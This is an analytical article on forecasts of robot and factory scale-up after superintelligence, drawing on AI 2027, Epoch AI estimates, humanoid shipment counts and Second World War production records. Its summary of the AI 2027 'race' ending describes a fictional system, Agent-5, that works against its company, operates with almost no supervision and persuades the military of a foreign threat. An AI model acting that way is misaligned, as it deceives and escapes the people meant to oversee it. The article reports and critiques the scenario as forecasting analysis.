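# How fast robots and factories could be built after superintelligence

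## What do the scenarios claim about robots and factories?

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Nobody has built it. Some forecasters who expect it soon think that within a year or two of its arrival, car plants and other factories would switch to making robots, which would help build more factories. Their model is the Second World War, when American car makers converted to aircraft and tank production within a few years. A robot here means any machine that does physical work under its own control, including humanoids, four-legged machines, factory arms, wheeled carriers and drones, so a forecast for one kind is weak evidence about another.

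The argument about speed depends mostly on three terms. Lead time is the time between ordering or starting something and having it in working use. A critical path is the longest chain of steps in a project that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest time the project can take. For example, builders cannot bolt down a press until the floor sets, however many builders there are. Doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double, and it depends on which quantity is measured. A factory that makes the same number of robots every year doubles the stock of robots in its second year, although its yearly production has not grown. Total output, the value of everything an economy makes, can double at yet another rate.

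### The buildout in AI 2027

The best-known version of the claim comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material as a narrative. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. The robots discussed here appear in the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain keeps using an AI system despite signs that the system is working against the company.

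In November 2027 OpenBrain starts using a successor system, Agent-5, internally. By the middle of 2028 Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field and runs OpenBrain's computers with almost no supervision. It convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States to the Chinese government. Both governments respond by creating networks of special economic zones, areas where a government applies lighter or different rules to attract industry. Inside the zones, officials waive red tape and the AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars.

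At this stage, Agent-5 relies on human workers for physical work. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to give them detailed instructions for building each factory. This step is important to the scenario because it lets the buildout start before any good robots exist. Some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and weapons, but most goes to building more capacity.

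In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the zones are producing a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. They describe these only as "a variety of robots", with no breakdown by type. The zones' total output would double in about a year if they could not trade with everyone else, and because they can, it doubles faster. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, and governments open more of them around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean.

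### Where the numbers come from

Kokotajlo and colleagues give their reasoning in a short box and a handful of footnotes. In their plan, existing factories first switch to mass-producing robots that a superintelligence has designed to be better and cheaper than today's. Those robots help build newer factories, which make better robots, and so on until the robot economy is as large as the human one. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume the first step goes about five times faster than the wartime conversion. In a footnote, they call this a reasonable guess for a million superintelligences running the process, after allowing for bottlenecks. They add that they are very uncertain, and they don't explain there how they arrived at the factor of five.

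Alexander explained some of the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His example is Willow Run, a bomber plant that the American government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. He credits this speed to near-unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. He thinks a superintelligence could get the same things. Investors would fund it, a government racing China would back it, and it would have no shortage of talent. An AI company could buy the factories, since OpenAI was worth more in 2025 than all American car companies except Tesla combined.

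Alexander cuts three years to one, which is a threefold speed-up rather than the footnote's fivefold, which would mean about seven months. He says he is sceptical of this part of the scenario but can object only "based on vague heuristics". His argument is strong on money and political will but weaker on how they would speed up construction, since Willow Run had plenty of both and still took three years. Any further speed-up has to come from better planning and better designs.

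Kokotajlo and colleagues use weight to estimate how fast a robot economy could grow after conversion. Tesla's Shanghai plant has about 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes some 750,000 cars a year, which at about two tons each weigh 1.5 million tons. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million square feet and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the Tesla plant would weigh about 600,000 tons, and probably less, because a skyscraper needs heavier supports. The plant therefore produces its own weight in cars in under half a year. They argue that a fully robotic economy could perhaps likewise reproduce itself in less than a year. They suggest that even this estimate could be far too slow, since some plants and insects double in weeks.

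The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the weight of the factories that make the plant's steel, glass, battery cells and chips, and of the mills and mines that supply those factories. A plant that produces its own weight in cars every five months can process a lot of material, but it may still be unable to make the presses, paint shops and furnaces needed for another plant.

In one footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they do not expect the robot economy to run out of materials, because it would first rely on shipments from the human economy and strip equipment from it, then open its own mines, including on the seabed, and find new ways of processing ore. In another footnote, they have economic growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about thirty, over a few years. The human economy takes roughly twenty years to double, so thirty times faster would mean total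 output doubling every seven or eight months. That fits the "about a year, or less" in the main text.

### A billion humanoids a year

For robot numbers, Alexander refers readers to *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a January 2025 essay by Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd supposes that robots become good enough to replace people in many physical jobs, causing a sudden, large rise in demand. When he wrote, humanoids cost about $100,000 each, and makers produced perhaps 10,000 a year. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar panels, a thousandfold increase in production would bring the price down to about $10,000. At that price, the hardware for a robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd thinks the full running cost would end up below a dollar an hour, and that buyers would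 soon want about a billion humanoids a year.

Todd estimates that converted car plants could reach a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years, based on the weight of cars they already produce. He treats this as a rough estimate, asking readers who know manufacturing whether the conversion is feasible and noting that a single part, such as a particular kind of sensor, might be the limit. If car plants cannot switch, he expects the scale-up to take "a lot longer". Going from 10,000 units a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year, as Tesla's did in many years. He then guesses that superintelligence could make a scale-up two to ten times faster than history allows, which would cut the 17 years to somewhere between 1.7 and 8.5.

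Todd told readers that they would find little new in his essay if they had followed Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written and spoken about advanced AI for many years. Shulman had set out the argument at length in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his account, AI first supplies the thinking, while existing factories and human workers do the physical work. Industry then switches to making robots, as it once switched to making weapons, and the robots take over the work of making more robots. Shulman had already outlined most of AI 2027's buildout, including people working under an AI's instruction.

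Kokotajlo answered Todd with two guesses about humanoid production. In the first, humans run everything and believe humanoids will win a war. He read American aircraft figures as showing that combat aircraft production rose tenfold over one to two years early in the Second World War, then roughly doubled every year. From this he assumed that humanoid production would rise tenfold each year, which takes it from 10,000 a year to a billion a year after five years. In the second guess, superintelligences direct the whole process and the government waives its rules. Kokotajlo then expects production to reach a billion a year within about one year, with better robots than today's. He found it easier to imagine things going faster than slower, but said he might be biased.

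The five-year guess does not follow from the history he cites. If production grew tenfold over the first one to two years and then only doubled each year, as he says aircraft did, it would reach 100,000 a year in that first rise and take about 13 more years to reach a billion, or fourteen to fifteen years in all. Todd made a milder version of this point, replying that the wartime economy had not quite managed tenfold growth for five years running. He did accept a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence as plausible.

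The one-year guess requires much faster growth. Going from 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings. To fit these into one year, yearly production has to double about every three weeks. The table compares the growth rates, starting from 10,000 humanoids a year in each case.

| Assumption | Time to reach a billion humanoids a year | Doubling time of yearly production |
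|---|---|---|
| 30% growth a year, which Todd treats as a floor | 44 years | 2.6 years |
| Twofold growth a year | 17 years | 1 year |
| Converted car plants (Todd), or humans in charge on a war footing (Kokotajlo) | 5 years | 3 to 4 months |
| Superintelligence in charge (Kokotajlo) | 1 year | 3 weeks |

A three-week doubling time is shorter than the time many suppliers take to deliver a machine tool. Production could still grow that fast if planners placed all the orders at the start and the plants opened in waves, each many times larger than the last, but not if each wave had to wait for the previous wave's output. Kokotajlo's guess therefore depends almost entirely on converting existing factories all at once.

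AI 2027 itself is much more cautious than this. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about one-eightieth of a billion. Getting there from 10,000 a year takes about ten doublings, or one every five weeks if the growth starts with Agent-5 in November 2027. The doublings could be slower if ordinary growth has raised production by then. If robot production afterwards grew only as fast as the zones' total output, it would pass a billion a year around the end of 2032. The two claims go by the same name, but evidence that rules out a billion robots in one year may not rule out a million a month.

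Todd also questioned the starting point, suggesting that today's humanoids may be too clumsy for the jobs that matter and that people might need a decade or more to reach even 10,000 *good* ones a year. Kokotajlo replied that software had been the obstacle. He said engineers can build a dexterous hand, but nobody had yet written a program that used one as deftly as a person does. If he is right, superintelligence would remove the problem almost at once. But if the hands themselves wear out or cost too much, the 17 doublings would start from a much smaller number.

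### The sceptical case

Sceptics respond that many things would slow this down. Engineers have to finish a robot that survives factory work and test it long enough to know that it does. Car plants need retooling (refitting to make a different product), and the new machines take time to make and deliver. Once firms run out of plants to convert, they need greenfield plants, built from scratch on new sites. Before robot makers can expand, their suppliers have to expand too, including makers of sensors, magnets, batteries and reducers, the gear units in robot joints that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The robots need chips, and chip plants take years to build. All these factories need electricity, which means new power stations and grid connections. Permits can hold up any of this, and workers have to be trained. Many of these steps have to happen in sequence,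 so speeding up one may not bring the finishing date forward at all, and the input in shortest supply limits output however plentiful the others are.

Alexander takes such delays seriously, and AI 2027 deals with them partly by placing them after superintelligence. Sceptics, as he describes them, expect AI to get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip plants, and use the proceeds to get smarter again. Slow construction would hold back every round, so the whole process would take decades. In Astral Codex Ten he objects that better research methods can carry AI to superintelligence on roughly the computers it already has, without new factories. The delays then all come afterwards, when a data centre full of superintelligences faces an otherwise unchanged world. Someone who accepts this account of the software can still reject the robot figures, and Alexander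 comes close to doing so.

### What dates the authors now give

When AI 2027 came out on April 3, 2025, its team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The team subsequently moved its forecasts later, then moved them earlier again in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

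In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They also said their dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

The largest change came on November 10. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds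 that such a system would arrive before 2029.

The evidence behind the shift is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than AI 2027 projected, and that the gap is widening.

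These dates are for software. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, the robot buildout would follow, and in the scenario production reaches a million robots a month about thirteen months after Agent-5 is first used. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes another use the team has found for its special economic zones. The plan recommends, rather than forecasts, that the United States and China confine AI-driven growth to these zones so that each can watch what the other is building.

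## How many robots are made today, and have makers met their targets?

Factories already make more than 12 million drones and more than 12 million robot vacuum cleaners a year, so whether AI 2027's forecast of a million robots a month is modest or extreme depends on which robots it covers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025 and how fast yearly production had grown since 2022. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these estimates and assume that growth continues at its recent rate.

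| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production | Doublings needed to reach 12 million a year | Time that would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 9.5 | 5 years |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 7.2 | 6 years |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 4.4 | 36 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | none | already there |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | none | already there |

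The world already makes more than a million robots a month if drones and robot vacuum cleaners count, but the scenario needs machines that can take over from the human workers in the zones. The closest machines in the table are humanoids and arms. To make a million a month, makers would have to produce 21 times as many arms as they did in 2025, or 750 times as many humanoids. Arms on wheeled bases might do much of the work, and a superintelligence need not prefer a human shape, so the true gap may lie between those two numbers.

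If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, the target would be close, with production reaching 12 million a year around 2030 and about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most people who buy humanoids today want them for research or marketing, since the robots can't do much useful work, so current sales are a poor guide to how many robots employers would buy. They still treat the trend as some evidence, because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage and makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines.

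They are more confident in the ten-month figure for four-legged robots, which customers buy for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers charge over 90% less for these than the American firm Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest costs about $1,600.

### Shipments in 2026

The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), which took the nine-month total past 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, shipments for the year will reach about 54,000. That would be 3.4 times the 2025 figure, equivalent to yearly shipments doubling about every seven months.

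Makers ship 16,000 humanoids a quarter, or 64,000 a year. The scenario's 12 million a year is about 190 times that. Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months, which would still bring output to roughly 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. From there, the scenario would need about six doublings in thirteen months, or one every nine or ten weeks. That is half the pace needed from a base of 10,000, but still about three times faster than humanoid makers have managed so far.

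Other firms give different counts. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and expects about 60,000 for the year, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). For 2025, Counterpoint counted 16,000 and the research firm Omdia just over 13,000, as Fortune (2026) reported. China's state news agency reported 14,400 from Chinese makers alone, about eight in ten of the world's total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide.

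One reason is that firms disagree about what a humanoid is. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most, has a line of robots with a human-like torso on wheels. Its rival Unitree argues that these aren't humanoids and suggests that Unitree would lead a count of two-legged robots, according to El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The disagreement hardly matters for the scenario, because the difference between 13,000 and 18,000 is less than half a doubling.

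### Targets and deliveries

Tesla has missed its targets by the widest margin. In 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that a thousand or more of its Optimus humanoids would be working in Tesla's factories in 2025 (Tangermann, *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, 2026). In January 2025 he raised the target to roughly 10,000 built by the end of the year. A year later he told investors that Tesla had several hundred, "primarily for learning, not productive tasks" (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*, 2026). Counterpoint's estimate was higher, at nearly 5% of the robots installed in 2025 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). That would be almost 800, less than a tenth of the 10,000 target.

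Tangermann, relaying a report in The Information, writes that output rose from a few dozen robots in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week by August, with more than 1,000 a week planned by the end of the year. Supply-chain reports had described a faster plan of 1,000 a week by the end of September and 2,500 by December.

On October 21 Tesla announced the first production-quality robots from its converted car lines in Fremont, California, according to a shareholder update quoted in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) points out that the update did not give the number built. Musk said the same day that most of a line for a million robots a year was in place, but that it would take at least a year to reach that rate, which is about 20,000 a week. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*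 (2026) reports that Musk now expects the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. Musk had also talked of building as many as a million robots in 2027, but a line that reaches full speed only at the end of that year would make far fewer.

The delays have more to do with the robot itself than with money or factory space. Musk said the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability still needed fixing, partly so that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. A Tesla engineer named the hand and the custom gears as some of the hardest parts. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they don't heal. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Tesla can't settle the production line while engineers are still changing some of them. The line's automated equipment has also caused trouble, according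 to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*.

Software is also a problem. Tesla's robots can take days to learn a basic task, even after hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. The company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect more data, so its first large batch won't do paid work.

Kokotajlo claimed that dexterous hands lacked only the software. Tesla's experience suggests that the software was missing but that the hardware wasn't ready either, at least for a durable hand that a factory can make in large numbers. A superintelligence might design a better hand quickly, but someone would still have to run it for a long time to find out when it breaks.

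Agility, an American humanoid maker, has a factory called RoboFab with a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes between 150 and 500. Judging by the output of car plants of the same size, they think the building could reach perhaps 60% of the target, so output is probably this low because of a lack of orders rather than space. Figure, another American start-up, shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, by Omdia's count.

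Chinese makers have done much better on volume. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, then about 9,700 and 7,000 in the first half of 2026. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had built 20,000 in all by September. AgiBot's public target is to exceed 10 billion yuan in revenue by 2027. It took in almost 2 billion in the first half of 2026, so it is still far from that target.

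UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells mainly to car and electronics plants, raised its 2026 target for its Walker S factory robot from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. Its share of third-quarter shipments implies that it shipped about 3,200 more, but part of that increase came from a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. The Walker S target still looks hard to reach.

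Chinese firms also picked an easier product. Unitree's main model, the G1, starts at about $16,000, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026), and its buyers are mostly researchers, teachers and entertainers who don't need a hand that lasts through a year of factory shifts. These firms' success shows that factories can make tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly anyone could mass-produce a robot that replaces a worker.

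### What humanoids do for money

In the first half of 2026, 33.6% of shipments went to entertainment and performance, 27% to data production and research, and 19% to guiding visitors in public places, according to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario. Manufacturing accounted for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots worldwide. In December Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage and that he expected clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Growth in the third quarter came mostly from theme parks, shops and reception work.

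Smart Analytics Global reports a more encouraging figure, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments. This may be consistent with Counterpoint's data, in which shows, guiding, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70.3%. The difference could be whether shows, such as dancing at a trade fair, count as commercial use. Robots are paid for that work, but it would not help a robot economy grow.

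Some humanoids work in factories. Figure's robots spent eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and took part in more than 30,000 vehicle production cycles, La Opinión reports. That is about 90 cycles a day, while Tesla's Shanghai plant makes around 2,000 cars a day. Wheeled robots from the Chinese firm AgiBot load and unload machines for electronics and car-parts makers. Galbot, also Chinese, has moved its robot pharmacies from trials to daily operation with the delivery company Meituan.

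Whether these jobs pay for the robots is less clear. Chinese regulators are slowing stock-market listings of humanoid makers while examining whether revenue tied to state-backed projects reflects real demand, according to *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

Robot makers could produce more than they do today, but demand is weak. Denain and Rivière estimate that existing suppliers of reducers could support about 500,000 humanoids a year if all their output went to robots, roughly thirty times the 2025 figure. If a software breakthrough made present robots useful, production could therefore grow a good deal before parts ran short. That depends on whether present bodies are good enough, and people who follow the field disagree. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker argues that the humanoids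 now on sale are far less sophisticated than people at handling objects. Another accepts that their thumbs may lack dexterity and touch sensing, but says that if better AI could run existing bodies, many would be available.

### Public forecasts

Market analysts expect far fewer robots than AI 2027 does. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that humanoid shipments will pass 510,000 in 2030, with yearly shipments roughly doubling each year. Smart Analytics Global also expects half a million by then. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 a year in China by 2030, counting only sales to outside buyers, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million a year in the early 2030s. If AI 2027's 12 million robots a year were all humanoids, that would be about 24 times IDC's figure, and two years sooner. None of these forecasts assumes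 superintelligence, so they are better read as guesses at ordinary growth.

Analysts' recent forecasts have been too low on sales and probably too optimistic about how soon factories and warehouses will use humanoids. In June Morgan Stanley expected Chinese makers to sell around 28,000 humanoids in 2026, but by Counterpoint Research's broader count they had shipped more than that by September. Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that cumulative installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of that year's robots. The first forecast looks safe, since at the present rate shipments would bring the total to 100,000 around the middle of 2027. The 72% forecast would require the factory and warehouse share to quadruple within a year or so.

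Denain and Rivière launched a set of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, alongside their study. The 23 people who answered an older question on the site, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), expected 3.47 million humanoids to be sold for household tasks alone before 2031. IDC's growth path adds up to only about a million humanoids for all uses from 2026 to 2030. The Metaculus figure deserves little weight because so few people contributed to it.

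In June 2025, 151 Metaculus users together gave a 10% chance that Tesla would make a thousand identical humanoids before 2028. At several hundred a week, Tesla would pass that number in about a month, although the question also requires that the robots walk, pick things up and work without a person controlling them. Musk's promises were far too high, but these forecasters seem to have been too pessimistic.

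## How fast did American industry convert in the Second World War?

Building AI 2027's million robots a month would require industry to grow far faster than its trend. The scenarios use American war production as their example of such growth. The armed forces accepted 255 new aircraft from the factories in January 1940 and 9,086 in March 1944, the peak month.

The aircraft figures below come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, the Army Air Forces' statistical record, and include some planes that Canadian plants made with American money. The tank figures come from WW2 Weapons' *U.S. arms production*. For 1942 and 1943, they agree with the rounded totals that *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952) took from army records.

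| Year | Military aircraft | Fighters among them | Tanks and self-propelled guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 1,689 | 331 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 4,421 | 4,052 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 10,780 | 24,997 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 24,005 | 29,497 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 38,895 | 17,565 |
| 1945 | 45,377 (to August) | 20,764 (to August) | 11,968 |

Figures for 1939 are less reliable. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996) gives 5,865 aircraft, which probably includes civilian planes, since military deliveries were only 255 a month in January 1940. Defense Media Network gives 325 tanks for 1939, but this is so close to the 1940 total that someone may have mixed up the years. The country had hardly any tank industry before then and made only 35 tanks between 1918 and 1933.

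Tank production is the strongest evidence for the fast scenarios. Output rose 75-fold between 1940 and 1942, doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo's guess of tenfold yearly growth for humanoid robots on a war footing implies a doubling every 3.6 months. Tank makers nearly matched that rate, but for two years rather than the five he assumed. Output grew by only 18% in 1943, and it fell in 1944, probably because the army ordered fewer tanks.

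Aircraft production grew more slowly. In the official monthly figures, deliveries of bombers and fighters went from 142 in January 1940 to 1,535 in March 1942, a tenfold rise in 26 months. They rose another 4.5-fold over the next two years, doubling about every eleven months. Kokotajlo's summary of the aircraft figures was roughly right, though the first tenfold rise took a little longer than he thought.

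Growth also slowed steadily. Monthly output of all military aircraft doubled in about six months during 1940, eight during 1941, ten during 1942 and eighteen during 1943. According to Crawford and Cook's figures, the value of everything the War Department bought grew fastest in the spring of 1942, by 52% in one quarter, a rate that would double it every five months. A year after Pearl Harbor, quarterly growth had dropped to 4%. They attribute the slowdown to shortages of workers, materials and factory space. Deliveries stayed level from the end of 1943 until the war was nearly over.

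### Six emergencies compared

Denain and Rivière estimated the factor by which production grew each year before and after six demand shocks, which are sudden, large rises in how much buyers want. The last column of the table converts the growth factor after each shock into a doubling time.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time of yearly production after |
|---|---|---|---|
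| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5.5 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 (no growth) | 4.65 times | 5.4 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
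| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 (no growth) | 1.7 times | 16 months |

These averages leave out a lot of variation. The tank figure matches average growth from 1940 to 1943, when output multiplied by 12, then 6, then 1.2 in successive years. Official fighter deliveries grew about 2.4 times a year over the same period, doubling every nine months, rather than 2.8 times a year. The worldwide drone figure is a poor guide to Ukraine, where production started in small workshops with no proper factories and rose to more than 2 million a year. Artillery shells are a simple, familiar product that Western governments badly wanted, but their makers still needed 16 months to double yearly production. One difference from the Second World War is that those governments did not put their whole economies on a war footing.

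Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock makes the yearly growth multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times larger. Rubber is well above that range and drones are a little below it. Denain and Rivière apply the range to robots in an example where the shock comes at the end of 2027, when they expect makers to be producing about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year. Three years later, yearly production reaches 10 to 30 million humanoids and 15 to 60 million four-legged robots, without accounting for shortages of parts.

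On that path, humanoid production would pass AI 2027's 12 million robots a year roughly two and a half to three years after the shock, rather than in the scenario's thirteen months. To meet the scenario's schedule from this base, production would have to double every nine or ten weeks, about two and a half times as fast as tank production did on average between 1940 and 1943. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a larger speed-up, to five times the pace of the wartime conversion. Humanoid makers would need all of that speed-up if they started from only 10,000 robots a year.

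A weakness of the method is that it assumes a shock multiplies the earlier trend. It therefore gives enormous forecasts for products that were already growing fast for unrelated reasons, such as humanoid robots. Rubber had no earlier trend to multiply, yet it grew faster than nearly everything else in the table.

### Willow Run, from groundbreaking to a bomber an hour

Ford broke ground at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. It was a greenfield plant, though people often cite it as a conversion. Its one product was the B-24, a four-engined bomber that another company, Consolidated, had designed and was already building in San Diego. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) quotes a Ford executive who visited San Diego and thought workers there were assembling the plane "as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes". Ford planned to build the bomber on an assembly line, like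 a car.

| Plant | B-24s in 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Willow Run | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 |
| Consolidated, San Diego | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 |

About twenty months after breaking ground at Willow Run, Ford had delivered two dozen B-24 bombers. Consolidated's older plant, which fitted each plane together by hand, made more B-24s for two years, until Willow Run overtook it in 1944. Ford's line was much better once it ran, but the army needed Consolidated's slower plant to get bombers in the meantime.

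The Henry Ford's museum page *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives the plant's rate as one bomber every 63 minutes. Running day and night at that rate, the plant would have made more than 8,000 bombers a year, twice what it delivered in 1944. The rate matches the 1944 deliveries if the plant ran about 80 hours a week, so the famous figure of a bomber an hour probably counts only working hours.

After Pearl Harbor, General Motors converted existing car and parts factories at Linden and Trenton, New Jersey, to build navy planes designed by the aircraft maker Grumman. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, the two plants delivered 26 planes in 1942, 2,546 in 1943 and 6,611 in 1944. Conversion got General Motors to volume production sooner than Ford managed with its new building, but it still took most of a year, even though the design was finished and the planes had only one engine.

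### What happened before Pearl Harbor

Measuring from December 1941 makes the conversion look faster than it was, because rearmament had already begun. In the spring of 1939 the Air Corps began a programme for 5,500 planes, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, in the official history, The Army Air Forces in World War II. The United States took no further decisive steps to rearm until Germany attacked France. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to make them, according to Ilzetzki. In 1944 the factories made nearly twice Roosevelt's goal in a single year, so experts have been badly wrong about industrial limits before.

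Britain, and France until its defeat, ordered American aircraft and helped pay for the plants to make them. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, spending on factory construction reached about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, and declined after the third quarter of that year. Ilzetzki found that spending on aircraft buildings produced working floor space about nine months later. Much of the floor space used in 1942 therefore came from decisions that officials and firms made before the United States entered the war.

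Historians differ in how much weight they give to 1940 and 1941. Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) stresses that by Pearl Harbor barely 5% of the real defence spending of 1940–45 had taken place, and factories had finished only one in twelve of the war's aircraft. The official history, *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, credits the later success largely to "bold prewar action" and the industrial capacity added in those two years. Both can be right, because the government and its allies got relatively few planes in that time but a great many factories.

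Engineers had also done most of the design work. The Army Air Forces fought the whole war with aircraft that were in production or under development before December 7, 1941, according to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, another chapter of the history. Taking a weapon from idea to combat rarely took less than three years and often took five or more, despite intensive efforts to shorten the process. Long development delayed output of the B-29, a much more advanced bomber than the B-24. The army accepted 3 in 1942, 92 in 1943 and 1,161 in 1944.

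AI 2027 has no buildup period like 1940 and 1941. Its boom begins within months of Agent-5's arrival. Any earlier buildup would have to come from investments that companies make for their own reasons, such as Tesla's Optimus line in Fremont.

### New plants and scarce materials

New plants mattered at least as much as converted ones, especially for aircraft. Floor space for making aircraft grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943. The number of engine and propeller plants rose from 41 to 81, and nearly all the new ones were considerably larger than the old. Across all manufacturing, according to Field, the government owned factories and equipment worth about 8% as much as everything private manufacturers owned in 1941, and 50% as much by 1944. Few private firms would have paid for plants that might have no customers once the war ended.

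Car makers contributed managers, workers and production methods as well as buildings. To free them, the government stopped most civilian car production. Annual car sales averaged 3.3 million between 1935 and 1941 and fell to 139 in 1943, according to *U.S. Economic Productivity 1941-1944*, a San Jose State University student paper. Todd's plan for converting car plants to make humanoids would also leave fewer cars for people who want them, and robot makers would have to outbid those buyers or have a government overrule them.

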